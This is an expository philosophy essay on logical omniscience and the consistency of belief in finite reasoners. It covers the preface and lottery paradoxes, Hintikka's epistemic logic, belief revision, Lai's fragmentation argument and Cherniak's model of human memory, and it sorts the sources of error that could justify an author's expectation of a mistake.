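# Logical omniscience and finite reasoners: which beliefs a reasoner can survey and what consistency it owes

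## Belief sets, consistency and the preface paradox

Logical omniscience means believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of one's beliefs. No finite reasoner can do this, because even a single belief has infinitely many consequences. Standard theories of rational belief still treat the ideal reasoner as logically omniscient, and they also require its beliefs to be consistent. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) challenges the consistency requirement with the example of an author who believes every statement in a carefully written book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. The author seems sensible, yet those beliefs cannot all be true.

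### The basic terms

A reasoner's *belief set* is everything it believes at a given time. If Ines believes that the museum closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, both beliefs are in her belief set, along with whatever she believes about her own name and the price of coffee.

A set of beliefs is *consistent* if they could all be true together, or, in the possible-worlds terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, if there is at least one possible world in which all of them are true. Ines's two beliefs are consistent. If she also believed that the museum is open today, any two of the three could still be true together, but not all three. So checking every pair of beliefs doesn't show that the whole set is consistent.

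A belief set has *deductive closure* if it contains everything that follows logically from it. If Ines believes "the museum is closed today" and her belief set is deductively closed, she also believes "the museum is closed today or it is snowing in Lima" and infinitely many other claims that follow. In standard logic, every claim follows from an inconsistent set, so a reasoner with deductively closed but inconsistent beliefs would believe everything.

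*Agglomeration* is the principle that someone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q may rationally believe "p and q". For example, if Ines rationally believes that the museum closes on Mondays, and also that today is Monday, she may rationally believe the single claim that the museum closes on Mondays and today is Monday.

Belief also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Ines, who loses track of the days when she travels, might have a credence of 0.97 that today is Monday. On the *threshold view*, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis after remarks by John Locke, to believe something is to have a credence in it above a fixed level. If the level is 0.95, Ines believes that today is Monday. The level must be below 1 for ordinary beliefs to count as beliefs. In an example of Roorda's, from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone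 fully believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States but refuses a bet that pays one dollar if he was and costs a million if he was not, which a person with credence 1 would have no reason to refuse.

### Why Hintikka's believers are omniscient

Most logicians still start from a model of belief that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In this model, a state of mind divides the possible worlds into those it leaves open and those it rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who wonders what is in her yard. There may be a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks, the dog never barks, and Zoe has sharp hearing but cannot see the yard. She hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. Only one of the remaining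 two has a dog, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

The example concerns knowledge, but the rule for belief has the same form: a reasoner believes p if and only if p is true in every world that its beliefs leave open. This rule implies logical omniscience. If the reasoner believes p, and q follows logically from p, then q is also true in every world that its beliefs leave open, so the reasoner believes q.

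1. By the rule, p is true in every open world.
2. Since q follows from p, q is true in every world in which p is true.
3. So q is true in every open world, and by the rule the reasoner believes q.

This argument holds however long the proof of q from p is, and whether or not anyone has found it. It also holds for conclusions that need many premises. Logical truths are true in all worlds, including the open ones, so every reasoner in the model believes all of them. The model also guarantees agglomeration, because if p and q are each true in every open world, then so is "p and q".

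Hintikka acknowledged the problem, writing that one cannot infer that a man knows q merely because q follows from something he knows, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He responded by reinterpreting the logic as a guide to what a person can defend. On this reading, if an argument he would accept could show someone that q follows from what he says he knows, it would be irrational for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q.

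Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, shows that this defence fails as stated. Some entailments involve sentences so long that no physical reasoner could parse them, so there is no argument the person would accept, yet according to the logic he still knows the conclusion. Conversely, nearly anyone will accept with little or no argument that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, but that is not a truth of logic and does not follow from Hintikka's rules. One can repair the definition by replacing "an argument he would accept" with "a logical proof". But then the defence is only that denying q is indefensible because q is provable, which is no reason to think that anyone knows q. Jago allows that the logic may still describe "idealized, superhuman reasoners", or what is implicit in the knowledge of real ones. Later logicians changed the model, for instance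 by admitting worlds with hidden contradictions.

### The preface and the lottery

Makinson took his example from a real book, R. L. Wilder's *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* (1952). In the preface, Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that the errors in the text were not their fault. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

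1. An author believes each statement in her book, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and has good grounds for each.
2. Readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, among statements that she once believed. From this experience she reasonably concludes that at least one of s₁, …, sₙ is false. This is her *preface belief*.
3. To say that at least one of the statements is false is to say that their conjunction is false: ¬(s₁ & s₂ & … & sₙ).
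4. Her belief set therefore contains s₁, …, sₙ and also ¬(s₁ & s₂ & … & sₙ). These cannot all be true, so she is inconsistent.
5. Now apply agglomeration. She rationally believes s₁ and rationally believes s₂, so she may rationally believe s₁ & s₂. Adding one statement at a time, she arrives after n − 1 applications at the whole conjunction, s₁ & s₂ & … & sₙ.
6. One further application joins this conjunction to the preface belief. She may now rationally believe (s₁ & … & sₙ) & ¬(s₁ & … & sₙ), which is a contradiction.

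The contradiction comes from the agglomeration step. Without it, the author's beliefs cannot all be true, but none of them need be absurd. Makinson stopped at step 4 and never used agglomeration. He already found it puzzling that a rational person could hold beliefs she *knows* to be incompatible, and he noted that a philosopher who expects some of her present views to turn out wrong is in the same position.

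His tentative answer was that "rational" can apply to each belief in a set or to the set as a whole. He argued that the example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational. He conceded that this has an unwelcome consequence, since an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change something. She has no idea what to change, because she has good grounds for each statement and for the preface belief. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, came to accept the possibility of rational inconsistent belief and looked for criteria that determine when a reasoner may reasonably keep an inconsistent set.

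Hintikka's model cannot represent this author. There is no possible world in which s₁, …, sₙ are all true and their conjunction is false, so no world is compatible with all her beliefs. Every claim is then trivially true in all worlds compatible with her beliefs, so the model counts her as believing everything. It therefore cannot distinguish a modest author from someone who believes every claim.

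Henry Kyburg had described a companion case in 1961. A lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. If a credence of 0.99 is enough for belief, a reasoner will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Agglomeration then permits the belief that every ticket will lose and one will win.

The lottery paradox depends on a rule that turns high probability into belief, so one can escape it by giving up the rule. This does not resolve the preface paradox, because the author infers from her past mistakes that her book contains an error, and she needs no numerical probabilities to do so. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, counts both paradoxes among the challenges to the threshold view.

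Kyburg kept the high-probability rule and rejected agglomeration. On his view, it is irrational to believe any claim that is bound to be false, but it can be rational to hold a set of beliefs that is bound to contain a falsehood. Many philosophers have followed him, but the position faces a serious objection. If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, the negation of any one of them follows from the rest. So a person who knows that her beliefs are jointly inconsistent has a valid argument against each of them from premises she accepts. If she may dismiss all of these arguments, it is hard to explain why anyone should ever change their mind on discovering a conflict.

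The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that Kyburg could reply by appealing to the number of claims involved. On this view, if four plausible claims cannot all be true, a person must decide which to drop, whereas an inconsistency spread thinly over thousands of claims is tolerable. This fits what people do, but it does not yet explain why the number of claims should affect what is rational. The obvious candidate explanation is that a person can consider four claims at once but not thousands.

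### Stored beliefs and their consequences

How many beliefs a reasoner must survey depends on what counts as a belief. In 1984 the computer scientist Levesque proposed a logic that separates *explicit* from *implicit* belief. A reasoner has fairly few explicit beliefs but infinitely many implicit ones, which include all the logical consequences of the explicit ones. Ines may explicitly believe that the museum closes on Mondays, but she believes at most implicitly that it closes on Mondays or Lima is under snow, which she will probably never think of.

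Theorists of belief revision, who study how beliefs should change in response to new information, similarly distinguish a finite *base* of stored sentences from its closure. The field's dominant theory works with closed sets, and many of its practitioners reserve the term "belief set" for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls the use of closed sets an unrealistic but useful idealization. It cites Isaac Levi's view that the closed set consists of what a person is *committed* to believing, which is typically more than the person actually believes.

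Whether a reasoner revises a belief base or its logical closure affects which beliefs return after being given up. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. This report is no reason to believe again in both the son and the daughter. But the closure also contained derived sentences such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". The dominant theory removes as little as possible, so it keeps that sentence when the belief that she had a child is given up. When that belief returns, the belief in a son returns with it, and so, by the same route, does the belief in a daughter. A reasoner who stored only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", and deleted both, would regain neither belief.

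Closure also hides the step that the preface paradox depends on. The bases {p, q} and {p & q} have the same consequences, so a theory defined only on closures cannot distinguish an author who believes each of her statements from one who also believes their conjunction.

### Three ways to fail at surveying one's beliefs

To *survey* a set of one's beliefs is to list them, hold them all in mind at once and test them jointly. A reasoner can fail at any of these.

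A reasoner can't list all its implicit beliefs because the list would have no end. Most people can't list all their explicit beliefs either, because they can't recall everything they have stored. A book, however, is already a list of its author's statements.

Holding beliefs together can fail even when every one of them is within reach. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives the case of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend explains afterwards: the bishop goes there, you have only two replies, and each of them loses. None of this is news to the player, who knew where the bishop could go and what each reply would permit. Schwarz calls this a problem of access rather than ignorance, and observes that in a typical case a person can put together two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight. (He also warns that some apparent lapses are only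 about words. Someone walking about in a T-shirt who does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit may simply not know the Fahrenheit scale.)

A reasoner may be able to list all its beliefs and hold them in mind together, yet be unable to test whether they are consistent. The axioms of a mathematical theory may fit on a single page, and a student can recite them all without being able to say whether some further claim conflicts with them. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was first proved, a mathematician who accepted the usual axioms and believed the theorem false had inconsistent beliefs, but nobody could have shown that they were inconsistent.

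The mathematician and the author of the preface face different obstacles, so the same excuse for inconsistency may not cover both. The mathematician cannot see the conflict, whereas the author sees it at once, because her preface belief is the denial of the conjunction of her other beliefs. Her difficulty is finding the false statement. Comparing her statements with one another may not help, since they may be consistent even if one is false. An excuse for her has to explain why she may leave a known conflict unrepaired.

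A *more capable finite reasoner* has far more memory, speed and accuracy than a person, but all three are still limited. It could list more of its beliefs, hold more of them in mind at once and test them for consistency faster. Its record would contain fewer errors, so it would have weaker grounds for the preface belief that a book of ordinary length contains a mistake. But it might well have many more beliefs to survey and write much longer books. Which of these failures, if any, excuses inconsistency, and would such a reasoner lose that excuse?

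## Thought experiments: when an author should expect to be wrong

An author can sensibly believe every statement in her long book and also believe that one of them is false, but someone who says "It is raining, and what I have just said is false" makes no sense. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, attributed the difference to the size of the set of beliefs that is said to contain an error. If the set contains only p, believing that something in it is false means believing both p and not-p. Believing that the set contains an error is hardly more reasonable if it contains p and q, but becomes much more reasonable if it contains everything a person believes.

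Cherniak's explanation is that people cannot survey what they believe. A person has too many beliefs to list, and human memory keeps them in separate files, so conflicts between beliefs in different files easily go unnoticed. Such a set of beliefs is very probably inconsistent already. Someone who realizes this loses little by adding one more belief that makes the inconsistency certain.

This comparison changes two things at once. A larger set is harder to survey and contains more claims that could be false, and either fact might explain why the preface belief becomes reasonable. Separating the two explanations requires a short set with a bad record and a long set that its owner can list.

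### Short lists and long ones

Suppose a birdwatcher writes down two identifications every morning, and a friend with better binoculars finds that at least one is wrong on nine mornings out of ten. Today the birdwatcher has written "willow warbler" and "marsh tit". She can easily survey both beliefs, and she has excellent evidence that at least one is false. But that evidence makes it hard for her to keep believing both, since their chances of being wrong must average at least 45 per cent. Strong evidence that one of two beliefs is false has to count heavily against at least one of them, whereas equally strong evidence that one of several hundred is false can leave each very well supported.

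*Once you think you're wrong, you must be right* (Williams 2018) describes a contestant who prepares for a pub quiz by writing out the capitals of all 196 countries from memory. She remembers that each answer appears in an expert geographer's list, and she knows that her memory is very accurate, so she has good reason to believe every answer. But when she has compared her lists with the geographer's, she has often found at least one mistake. On quiz night she recites all 196 capitals and adds that at least one of these statements is wrong.

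Her addition seems sensible, even though she has just listed the whole set. She probably can't hold all 196 statements in mind at once, but doing so would not help much. She would find 196 familiar answers with no conflict among them, and her record of past slips would be unchanged. So a preface belief can be reasonable even for someone who can survey the beliefs it covers.

Williams designed this case to avoid a flaw he found in Makinson's. Makinson's author can consistently believe s₁, …, sₙ and also believe that the book contains an error, because for all she believes, the book might contain some further statement that is false. She would be inconsistent if she believed the denial of the whole conjunction, but a preface that spelled out this denial could be longer than the book, and nobody can think a thought that long. The contestant avoids the difficulty by using the phrase "at least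 one of *these*" to pick out the statements she has just made.

Williams gives a real example. In the preface to *A Hundred Years of Philosophy* (1957), John Passmore writes, "This book contains a large number of errors". A. R. Lacey suggested in 1970 that a modest author need only say that there are *probably* errors, which is consistent with believing every statement in the book. Williams answers that induction supports conclusions about the world, not just about probabilities. If someone panics that all the oxygen in the room is about to gather in one corner, the right reply is "That won't happen", not "That's very unlikely".

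Smith, in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, sides with Lacey. He asks us to imagine a reviewer who writes that a book contains errors purely because it is long and ambitious. Smith argues that this would be out of line, and that the author has even better evidence for her statements than the reviewer has. But the reviewer may be at fault for publishing the remark rather than for believing it. Smith notes that readers would assume the reviewer had evidence against particular claims. A publisher who budgets for a page of corrections before the book comes out doesn't imply that such evidence exists, and seems prudent.

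Smith does accept a different case, from Julien Dutant and Clayton Littlejohn. Anita answers 100 general-knowledge questions, confident of every answer. The quizmaster, whom she trusts completely, tells her that exactly one answer is wrong but not which. She could give up every answer, but then she would no longer believe that Sacramento is the capital of California. She could give up a few, but she would have to choose almost at random, because finding the weakest would mean comparing the evidence for all 100 and working out which answers support one another. Or she could keep all her answers and believe the quizmaster too. Smith thinks this is her best option, and therefore rational.

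He also thinks that the claims a person has *justification* for believing, roughly those that fit her evidence, must be consistent. To hold both views he has to separate justification from rationality, which he does with a puzzle. One of two men always lies and the other always tells the truth. A reliable friend has told Anita that the man on the right is the truth-teller. Someone now asks that man whether the other one would claim to be the truth-teller, and he answers "No". Only the liar could give this answer. Anita's evidence now counts against her belief, but she needs time to work that out, and until then she does better to keep the belief than to drop it on a hunch. Likewise, the quizmaster's announcement destroys her justification for at least some of her quiz answers, but she cannot readily tell which.

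On this account, Anita's excuse depends on her speed. A reasoner that could instantly compare the support for 100 answers would have no excuse for keeping the weakest. (Smith remarks that an ideal agent could not even face Anita's decision, because being able to do logic instantly would change the options.) But his principles also imply, uncomfortably, that if the 100 answers are independent and equally well supported, Anita loses her justification for every one of them. Even a perfect reasoner would then have to stop believing that Sacramento is the capital of California, because either that answer or one of 99 equally good ones is wrong.

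### Everything one believes

The preface belief can also cover a person's whole belief set. In the version that Williams calls Modesty, someone has often discovered that the very large sets of beliefs she held in the past included false ones. She concludes that at least one of her other present beliefs is false. If that conclusion is true, one of the others is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Williams argues that she must be inconsistent here to be rational, because she has excellent evidence for the conclusion and noticing the inconsistency doesn't weaken that evidence.

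He prefers this version because of an objection by Doris Olin. In her chapter *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability* (2002), she defends what she calls "the conservative position", the view that inconsistent beliefs are always unreasonable, against several arguments. In *Consistency and Epistemic Probability* (1998), she had already rejected an argument for rational inconsistency that relies on how strongly a person's total evidence supports each belief. Her objection to the quiz contestant would be that rational inconsistency leads to rational contradiction. If at least one of the 196 statements is wrong and the other 195 are right, then Kabul is not the capital of Afghanistan. If the contestant may believe whatever she sees to follow from her justified beliefs taken together, then she may believe that Kabul is not the capital and still believe that it is.

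Williams grants that this counts against the capitals case unless one gives up agglomeration or the principle about what follows. But nobody can construct the same argument from Modesty, because a person would have to conjoin all but one of her beliefs and see what follows. Many of her beliefs are unconscious or fleeting, the conjunction would be too long to think, and each belief she formed about what she believes would be one more to include.

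In Modesty, past mistakes are the evidence for the preface belief, and the inability to survey one's beliefs keeps that belief from producing a contradiction. A more capable finite reasoner could lose this protection for a particular book, because it could conjoin all the book's statements and draw the conclusion. It would probably keep the protection for its total belief set, since more memory doesn't remove the difficulty of listing beliefs about one's own beliefs.

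The words "leaving this conclusion aside" prevent a paradox. Williams also considers, more tentatively, a person who believes that her beliefs, *including this one*, contain a falsehood. If that belief were false, all her beliefs would be true, including that one, which is impossible. So it must be true, and one of her other beliefs must be false. She seems to have proved her own error without any evidence. But if all her other beliefs happen to be true, the belief is true if and only if it is false, like the sentence "This sentence is false". A belief that excludes itself expresses the same modesty without the paradox.

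### Errors that could only be logical

All these people could be wrong about matters of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Roy Sorensen's in which the only possible errors are logical. A student must pick 100 truths from a list that mixes tautologies, which are true in every possible world, with contradictions, which are true in none. He believes each of his 100 answers but also modestly believes that at least one is false.

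1. Suppose one of his answers is false. The only falsehoods on the list are contradictions, so he believes a contradiction.
2. Suppose instead that all his answers are true. Then they are all tautologies, and so is their conjunction.
3. His modest belief denies that conjunction, and the denial of a tautology is a contradiction. So he believes a contradiction in this case too.

This is awkward for Kyburg, who allowed inconsistent sets of beliefs but not belief in a single claim that is bound to be false. If the student has made mistakes in every previous test of this kind, his modesty seems as reasonable as the historian's. One could protect Kyburg's rule by limiting it to claims that a person can recognize as impossible. Williams makes a similar allowance for mathematicians before Kurt Gödel who believed that arithmetic is decidable, that is, that some mechanical procedure could settle every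 question in it. Their belief could not have been true, but nobody could have expected them to know that.

Suppose the student is logically omniscient. He recognizes every tautology on sight, and no document or witness can mislead him, because the answers depend on nothing outside the test paper. He therefore has no reason to expect a mistake. But if he sits a history exam instead, he cannot tell by logic alone whether his textbook was right. Wilder's book, from which Makinson took the original example, was about the foundations of mathematics, so its author was in some ways closer to the logic student than to a historian. The difference between the two exams matters for a recent attempt to dissolve the paradox.

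### Lai's dilemma

In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) argues that no author's rational beliefs are inconsistent. His example is Anna, who has written a history book and says in the preface that it contains at least one false claim. He says the norm that her beliefs should be consistent combines two assumptions. The first is that a person's beliefs form a single system, which guides everything she does, and the second is that the parts of this system should be consistent with one another.

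Lai then considers whether Anna's beliefs are unified. If they are divided, as he thinks ordinary people's are, with separate bodies of belief guiding her in different situations, then the norm rests on a false assumption and does not bind her. If they are unified, then she has perfect access to all of them and no good reason to believe the preface claim, so she should never have written it. His main argument is short:

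1. If Anna's beliefs form a unified whole, she is not justified in believing the preface claim.
2. She is justified in believing the preface claim.
3. So her beliefs do not form a unified whole.

Someone who insists that Anna's beliefs *are* unified can keep the first premise and conclude that she has no justification for the preface claim. Lai accepts this, because he sees no conflict between rationality and consistency on either view.

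The case of the divided author does not support Lai's conclusion that, because the norm does not apply to Anna, her beliefs remain consistent. Storing beliefs in separate compartments doesn't change whether they could all be true together. Division might show that nobody should criticize Anna for her inconsistency, but that conclusion is weaker, and Makinson could accept it. Division also probably doesn't explain the quiz contestant, who states 196 capitals and her disclaimer in the same few minutes, on the same topic and for the same purpose.

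The first premise is more important, because the whole treatment of the unified author depends on it. Lai supports it in two ways. He says that if Anna had constant access to all her beliefs, she would answer "yes" when asked about each of her statements, and these answers should lead her to say "no" when asked whether the book contains a false one. He also imagines a two-sentence book whose author vividly remembers both sentences and the justification for each. It would be absurd for this author to add that one of them is false. Lai thinks a logically omniscient author is in the same position with a book of ordinary length as the rest of us are with a book of two sentences.

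### Perfect access and misleading evidence

Suppose Anna writes that two kings signed a treaty on 4 May, because the only surviving copy bears that date. In fact they signed on 5 May, and a clerk wrote the wrong date. Now suppose she also has a perfect memory and unlimited powers of deduction, so she recalls exactly every document she has ever read and draws every conclusion that follows from them. This gives her perfect access to her beliefs, but her evidence for them is still imperfect. Nothing she has read conflicts with 4 May, so she still believes the wrong date, and she is perfectly reasonable to do so.

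She also remembers her earlier books and the corrections readers sent in. If she relied on misleading documents like this one in each of those books, she has good reason to expect that she has done so again. A better memory helps her remember this evidence more reliably, and better logic does not refute it.

Olin doubted that past error supports such predictions. She pointed out that a method of forming beliefs can fail to guarantee truth without being reliably connected to falsehood. Her example was reading tea leaves, which has led people into error but is no better a guide to what is false than to what is true. Williams replied that the inference requires only the assumption that a method which has produced occasional errors will continue to do so, not that the method tends towards falsehood. People rely on the same assumption when they predict that a large shipment of glasses will include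 a broken one.

Anna's "yes" answers lead to a final "no" only if believing each statement entitles her to believe all of them together. This principle is called agglomeration, and Kyburg and many others reject it because of cases like this one. Even someone who accepts it has to admit that Anna now has strong evidence on both sides. Agglomeration implies that she can't keep all of these beliefs, but it doesn't show that the preface belief is the one she should give up.

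The two-sentence book has the same weakness as Cherniak's comparison. Its author can easily survey it, but he has also made only two statements about which he could have been misled. A fairer test would use a longer book that is just as easy to survey, and Lai's verdict then looks much less secure. Even if Anna can hold 5,000 statements in mind as easily as other people hold two, she has still relied on thousands of documents.

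Lai anticipates part of this objection, namely that even a unified Anna could have missed evidence against one of her assertions. He replies that this leads to scepticism. A person who has just left a room rationally believes that the furniture is still in it, although a skilled thief, aliens or an evil demon might have removed it. If we had to take such possibilities into account, he says, we could not rationally believe most ordinary facts.

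This is a good reply to an author who merely imagines that she could be wrong, but Anna has a history of corrections. Ryan, in *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency*, uses the same room to draw this distinction. Under normal conditions, she says, a person has no reason at all to think that the furniture has gone, and has long experience of furniture staying where it is. She then imagines a therapist who warns a couple that on one of the next million days, without any sign beforehand, the husband will throw all the furniture out of the window. The couple now has actual evidence that the furniture will disappear at some point, and Ryan thinks that this changes what they may believe about any given day. An author with several pages of corrections also has this kind of evidence.

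The preface belief does not by itself lead to scepticism. Anna can believe that one of her statements is false while still believing each of them. She would have to give them all up only if evidence that some statement is false took away her right to believe any particular one, and people who tolerate inconsistency deny that it does. Richard Foley, from whom Lai takes the furniture example, used it to defend such tolerance. As Ryan reports, he argued that our evidence that a given lottery ticket will lose is at least as strong as our evidence that the furniture is still in the room. Refusing to believe that the ticket will lose therefore leads toward scepticism, while people who believe it of every ticket have inconsistent but rational beliefs.

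Lai's premise is therefore true of the omniscient logic student and false of the omniscient historian, unless "perfect information access" (part of his definition of a logically omniscient agent) means access to all the facts about the past. In that case the historian would be omniscient in the ordinary sense, and would unsurprisingly have no errors to apologize for.

### Whether one may stay inconsistent knowingly

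Philosophers also disagree about whether an author may keep her beliefs once she knows that they conflict. Some consistency requirements are undisputed. Littlejohn (2024) points out that beliefs must be consistent if they are all true, or if they are all knowledge, since only true beliefs can be knowledge. The interesting requirements concern properties that false beliefs can also have, such as rationality.

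Peter Klein argued in 1985 that a person can rationally believe each member of an inconsistent set if the set is large enough. According to Lai, Klein even thought such a belief set deserves praise, because it shows an open mind and a readiness to re-examine the evidence. Ryan reports that Klein avoided contradictions by denying that the conjunction of justified beliefs is always justified.

Williams gives further reasons for treating the author more leniently than someone who believes both p and not-p. Exactly one of that person's two beliefs must be false, and the person knows which question to reopen. The author may have only one false belief among thousands, and all the others might be knowledge. She cannot tell from the inconsistency alone where the mistake is. If the inconsistency were a reason to give up any one of her statements, it would be an equally good reason to give up all the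 others, and she would lose many true beliefs to remove a single false one.

Ryan takes the opposite view of known inconsistency. In her dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), she argued that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one they *know* to be inconsistent. Her later paper explains why with an example. A book has disappeared from your office, and only two colleagues, Ned and Mark, have been in the room. Each denies taking it, and since both are honest, you believe them. Then you establish that one of them did take it. You can no longer believe both denials, and since you have no more reason to suspect one colleague than the other, you should believe neither. Your belief that George Washington was the first president is unaffected, because the new evidence has no bearing on it.

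Ryan generalizes this as the Avoid Falsity Principle. It concerns *competing* statements, which are individually reasonable until some counterevidence calls them into question as a group. Even if someone has good reason to believe each competing statement, they are not justified in believing any of them if they also have good reason to believe that at least one is false, or are justified in suspending judgement about whether one is. This gives a plausible answer for Ned and Mark, and Ryan uses it to argue that nobody is justified in believing that a particular lottery ticket will lose. She replies to the charge of scepticism that such situations are very odd and mostly do not arise.

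Her principle seems much less plausible when the set is large. It would require Anita to give up all 100 of her quiz answers. Long books are a more serious difficulty because they are ordinary. According to Williams, Ryan's view in 1991 was that an author is justified in believing only that her book *might* contain an error. But an author who believes only that has presumably suspended judgement about whether it does contain one, and the principle applies to her too. She would lose her justification for every statement in the book.

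Ryan could answer that a general record of fallibility does not call any particular statements into question, so the statements in a book do not compete. This would protect the author's beliefs, but the principle would then not count against her holding the preface belief as well. The examples suggest the more moderate conclusion that known inconsistency matters a great deal when it is confined to a few beliefs, and much less when it could lie anywhere among thousands.

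Even on Klein's view, an author who knows that her beliefs conflict should be ready to re-examine them. How much she should re-examine depends on her abilities. A person can recheck a few doubtful dates before the printer's deadline. A more capable finite reasoner might be able to recheck every statement in a book several times, and if that took only a minute, it would have little excuse not to. After that, only the possibility of errors that checking cannot find would support a preface belief.

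### Three sources of error

Suppose readers sent in 30 corrections to Anna's last book. In 12 cases, she had misremembered something she had read correctly (*failed recall*). In 6, she had not noticed that the statement conflicted with other things she believed (*unnoticed entailment*), as when she gave a general's age at a battle that did not fit his date of birth. In the other 12, all her evidence pointed to the wrong answer, as with the misdated treaty (*misleading evidence*). Three reasoners are about to publish books of similar length on similar subjects. The table shows whether each source of error gives each of them a reason to expect a mistake.

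| Source of error | A person | A more capable finite reasoner | A logically omniscient reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | Yes | Hardly, for one book; yes, for a body of work large enough to strain its memory | No, if it also has a perfect memory |
| Unnoticed entailment | Yes | Hardly, for a history book; yes, for difficult mathematics | No |
| Misleading evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

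Lai's definition adds perfect memory because logical omniscience doesn't include it. A reasoner could believe every consequence of its beliefs and still misremember the capital of Australia. An omniscient author with perfect memory can disregard 18 of the 30 corrections, because they record failures she isn't subject to. The other 12 are as good a guide to errors in her next book as they are to errors in Anna's.

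A more capable finite reasoner should sort its own past errors in the same way. If it has doubled its memory since its last book, the memory slips in that book are little evidence about the next one, but the errors caused by forged letters and careless clerks are still relevant. It therefore has some reason to expect errors in a long history book, however carefully it has checked its work. Sorensen's logic test involves no misleading evidence, so there the reasoner should expect mistakes only if the sentences are too long or complicated for it. It has stronger reasons for a preface belief about everything it believes than about any single book, because its beliefs include all the historical claims as well as all the mathematical ones.

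As Lai says, the omniscient historian cannot hold the preface belief together with all her statements, even though she has good evidence that one of them is false. Her beliefs are deductively closed, so if she added the preface belief to her statements, she would believe every claim. She has to give up either the preface belief or her outright belief in some of the statements, and she knows no better than Anna which of them are false. Anna can keep all these beliefs because she does not draw every conclusion that follows from them.

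## Psychological evidence: how people store and check their beliefs

People often fail to draw conclusions that they would find obvious and useful. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact as laboratory lore about contamination and the second as microbiological theory, so they were unlikely to think of the two together.

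### Cherniak's model of memory

Cherniak takes his model from the experimental psychology of his time. *Working memory*, which he calls short-term memory, holds what a person is thinking about now, sometimes unconsciously, as when someone drives properly while talking about something else. It has room for about six "chunks", meaningful units such as randomly chosen words, and a chunk fades in less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. *Long-term memory* has no practical size limit, and some of its contents last indefinitely.

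The figure of six goes back to a 1956 paper by George Miller. Later estimates are lower. A widely cited 2001 review by Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four chunks. Neither number translates directly into a number of beliefs, because a chunk can contain a lot. A chess master, for example, may treat a familiar arrangement of pieces as one chunk.

In this model, reasoning happens only in working memory. A person must copy two beliefs there from long-term memory before she can draw a conclusion from them or notice that they conflict. Some psychologists think that beliefs in long-term memory can also change, for instance by blending with older knowledge, but far less than those in working memory. Long-term memory is too large to search completely, so a person searches part of it, and how she has grouped her beliefs affects which ones she finds.

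In Cherniak's main example, a man called Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty. He does not want to die, but he holds a lighted match near the tank to see inside.

1. Smith believes that an open flame can ignite petrol. He has filed this belief under ways of starting fires.
2. He also believes that his match has an open flame, and would not dream of touching the tip. But he has filed this belief under sources of light.
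3. Because he needs to see into the tank, he searches his beliefs about sources of light and not his beliefs about starting fires.
4. The two beliefs are therefore never in working memory together, and he does not infer that he is in danger.

Cherniak argues that Smith still believes his match could ignite something, even at the moment he overlooks this, because people would otherwise be implausibly indecisive. Someone who acts on a belief in the morning, overlooks it at noon and acts on it again in the evening would have changed his mind twice. It is more natural to say that he had the belief all day and failed to recall it at noon.

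### Two standards of rationality

Suppose Jones proves early in a long derivation that a = b, and several pages later that b = c. Later he wonders whether a = c and cannot work it out. This is understandable if he is not thinking of the two earlier results. But if someone reminds him of both and he still cannot see that a = c, we will suspect that he is insincere or has not understood the reminder. Cherniak concludes that we apply a stricter standard of rationality to the beliefs a person has in mind than to the beliefs they have stored.

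He argues that any reasoner with this kind of memory needs both standards:

1. To have beliefs at all, a reasoner must draw some of the useful inferences from them and remove some of the inconsistencies among them. If something did neither, we would deny that it had beliefs.
2. Stored beliefs are inert, so unnoticed conflicts and missed inferences accumulate among them.
3. The reasoner can repair these defects only in working memory.
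4. If it reasoned no better in working memory than the looser standard requires, its repairs could not make up for the accumulating defects, and its stored beliefs would fall below even that standard.
5. So it must meet a higher standard for the beliefs it has in mind than for those in its store.

This argument does not depend on the number six, and Cherniak says it applies to creatures with a quite different psychology. But it shows only that a reasoner must do better in working memory than in its store, not that the beliefs in working memory must be perfectly consistent.

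An author can usually satisfy even that stronger demand. So can the quiz contestant who recites 196 capitals and adds that at least one of her answers is wrong. If she can hold only six beliefs in mind at once, she can think of the disclaimer together with five of the capitals. These six beliefs are consistent, because the mistake could be among the other 191 answers. She may know that her answers and her disclaimer cannot all be true, but she never has the whole inconsistent set in mind at once.

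Cherniak defends the filing of beliefs in a similar way, arguing that "global rationality requires some local irrationality." If people recalled beliefs at random, their actions would have no sensible relation to what they believe. If they searched all of memory, they would miss the chance to act. They therefore have to search a part of memory likely to be relevant, which requires grouping related beliefs. As a result, they tend to miss conflicts between beliefs in different groups.

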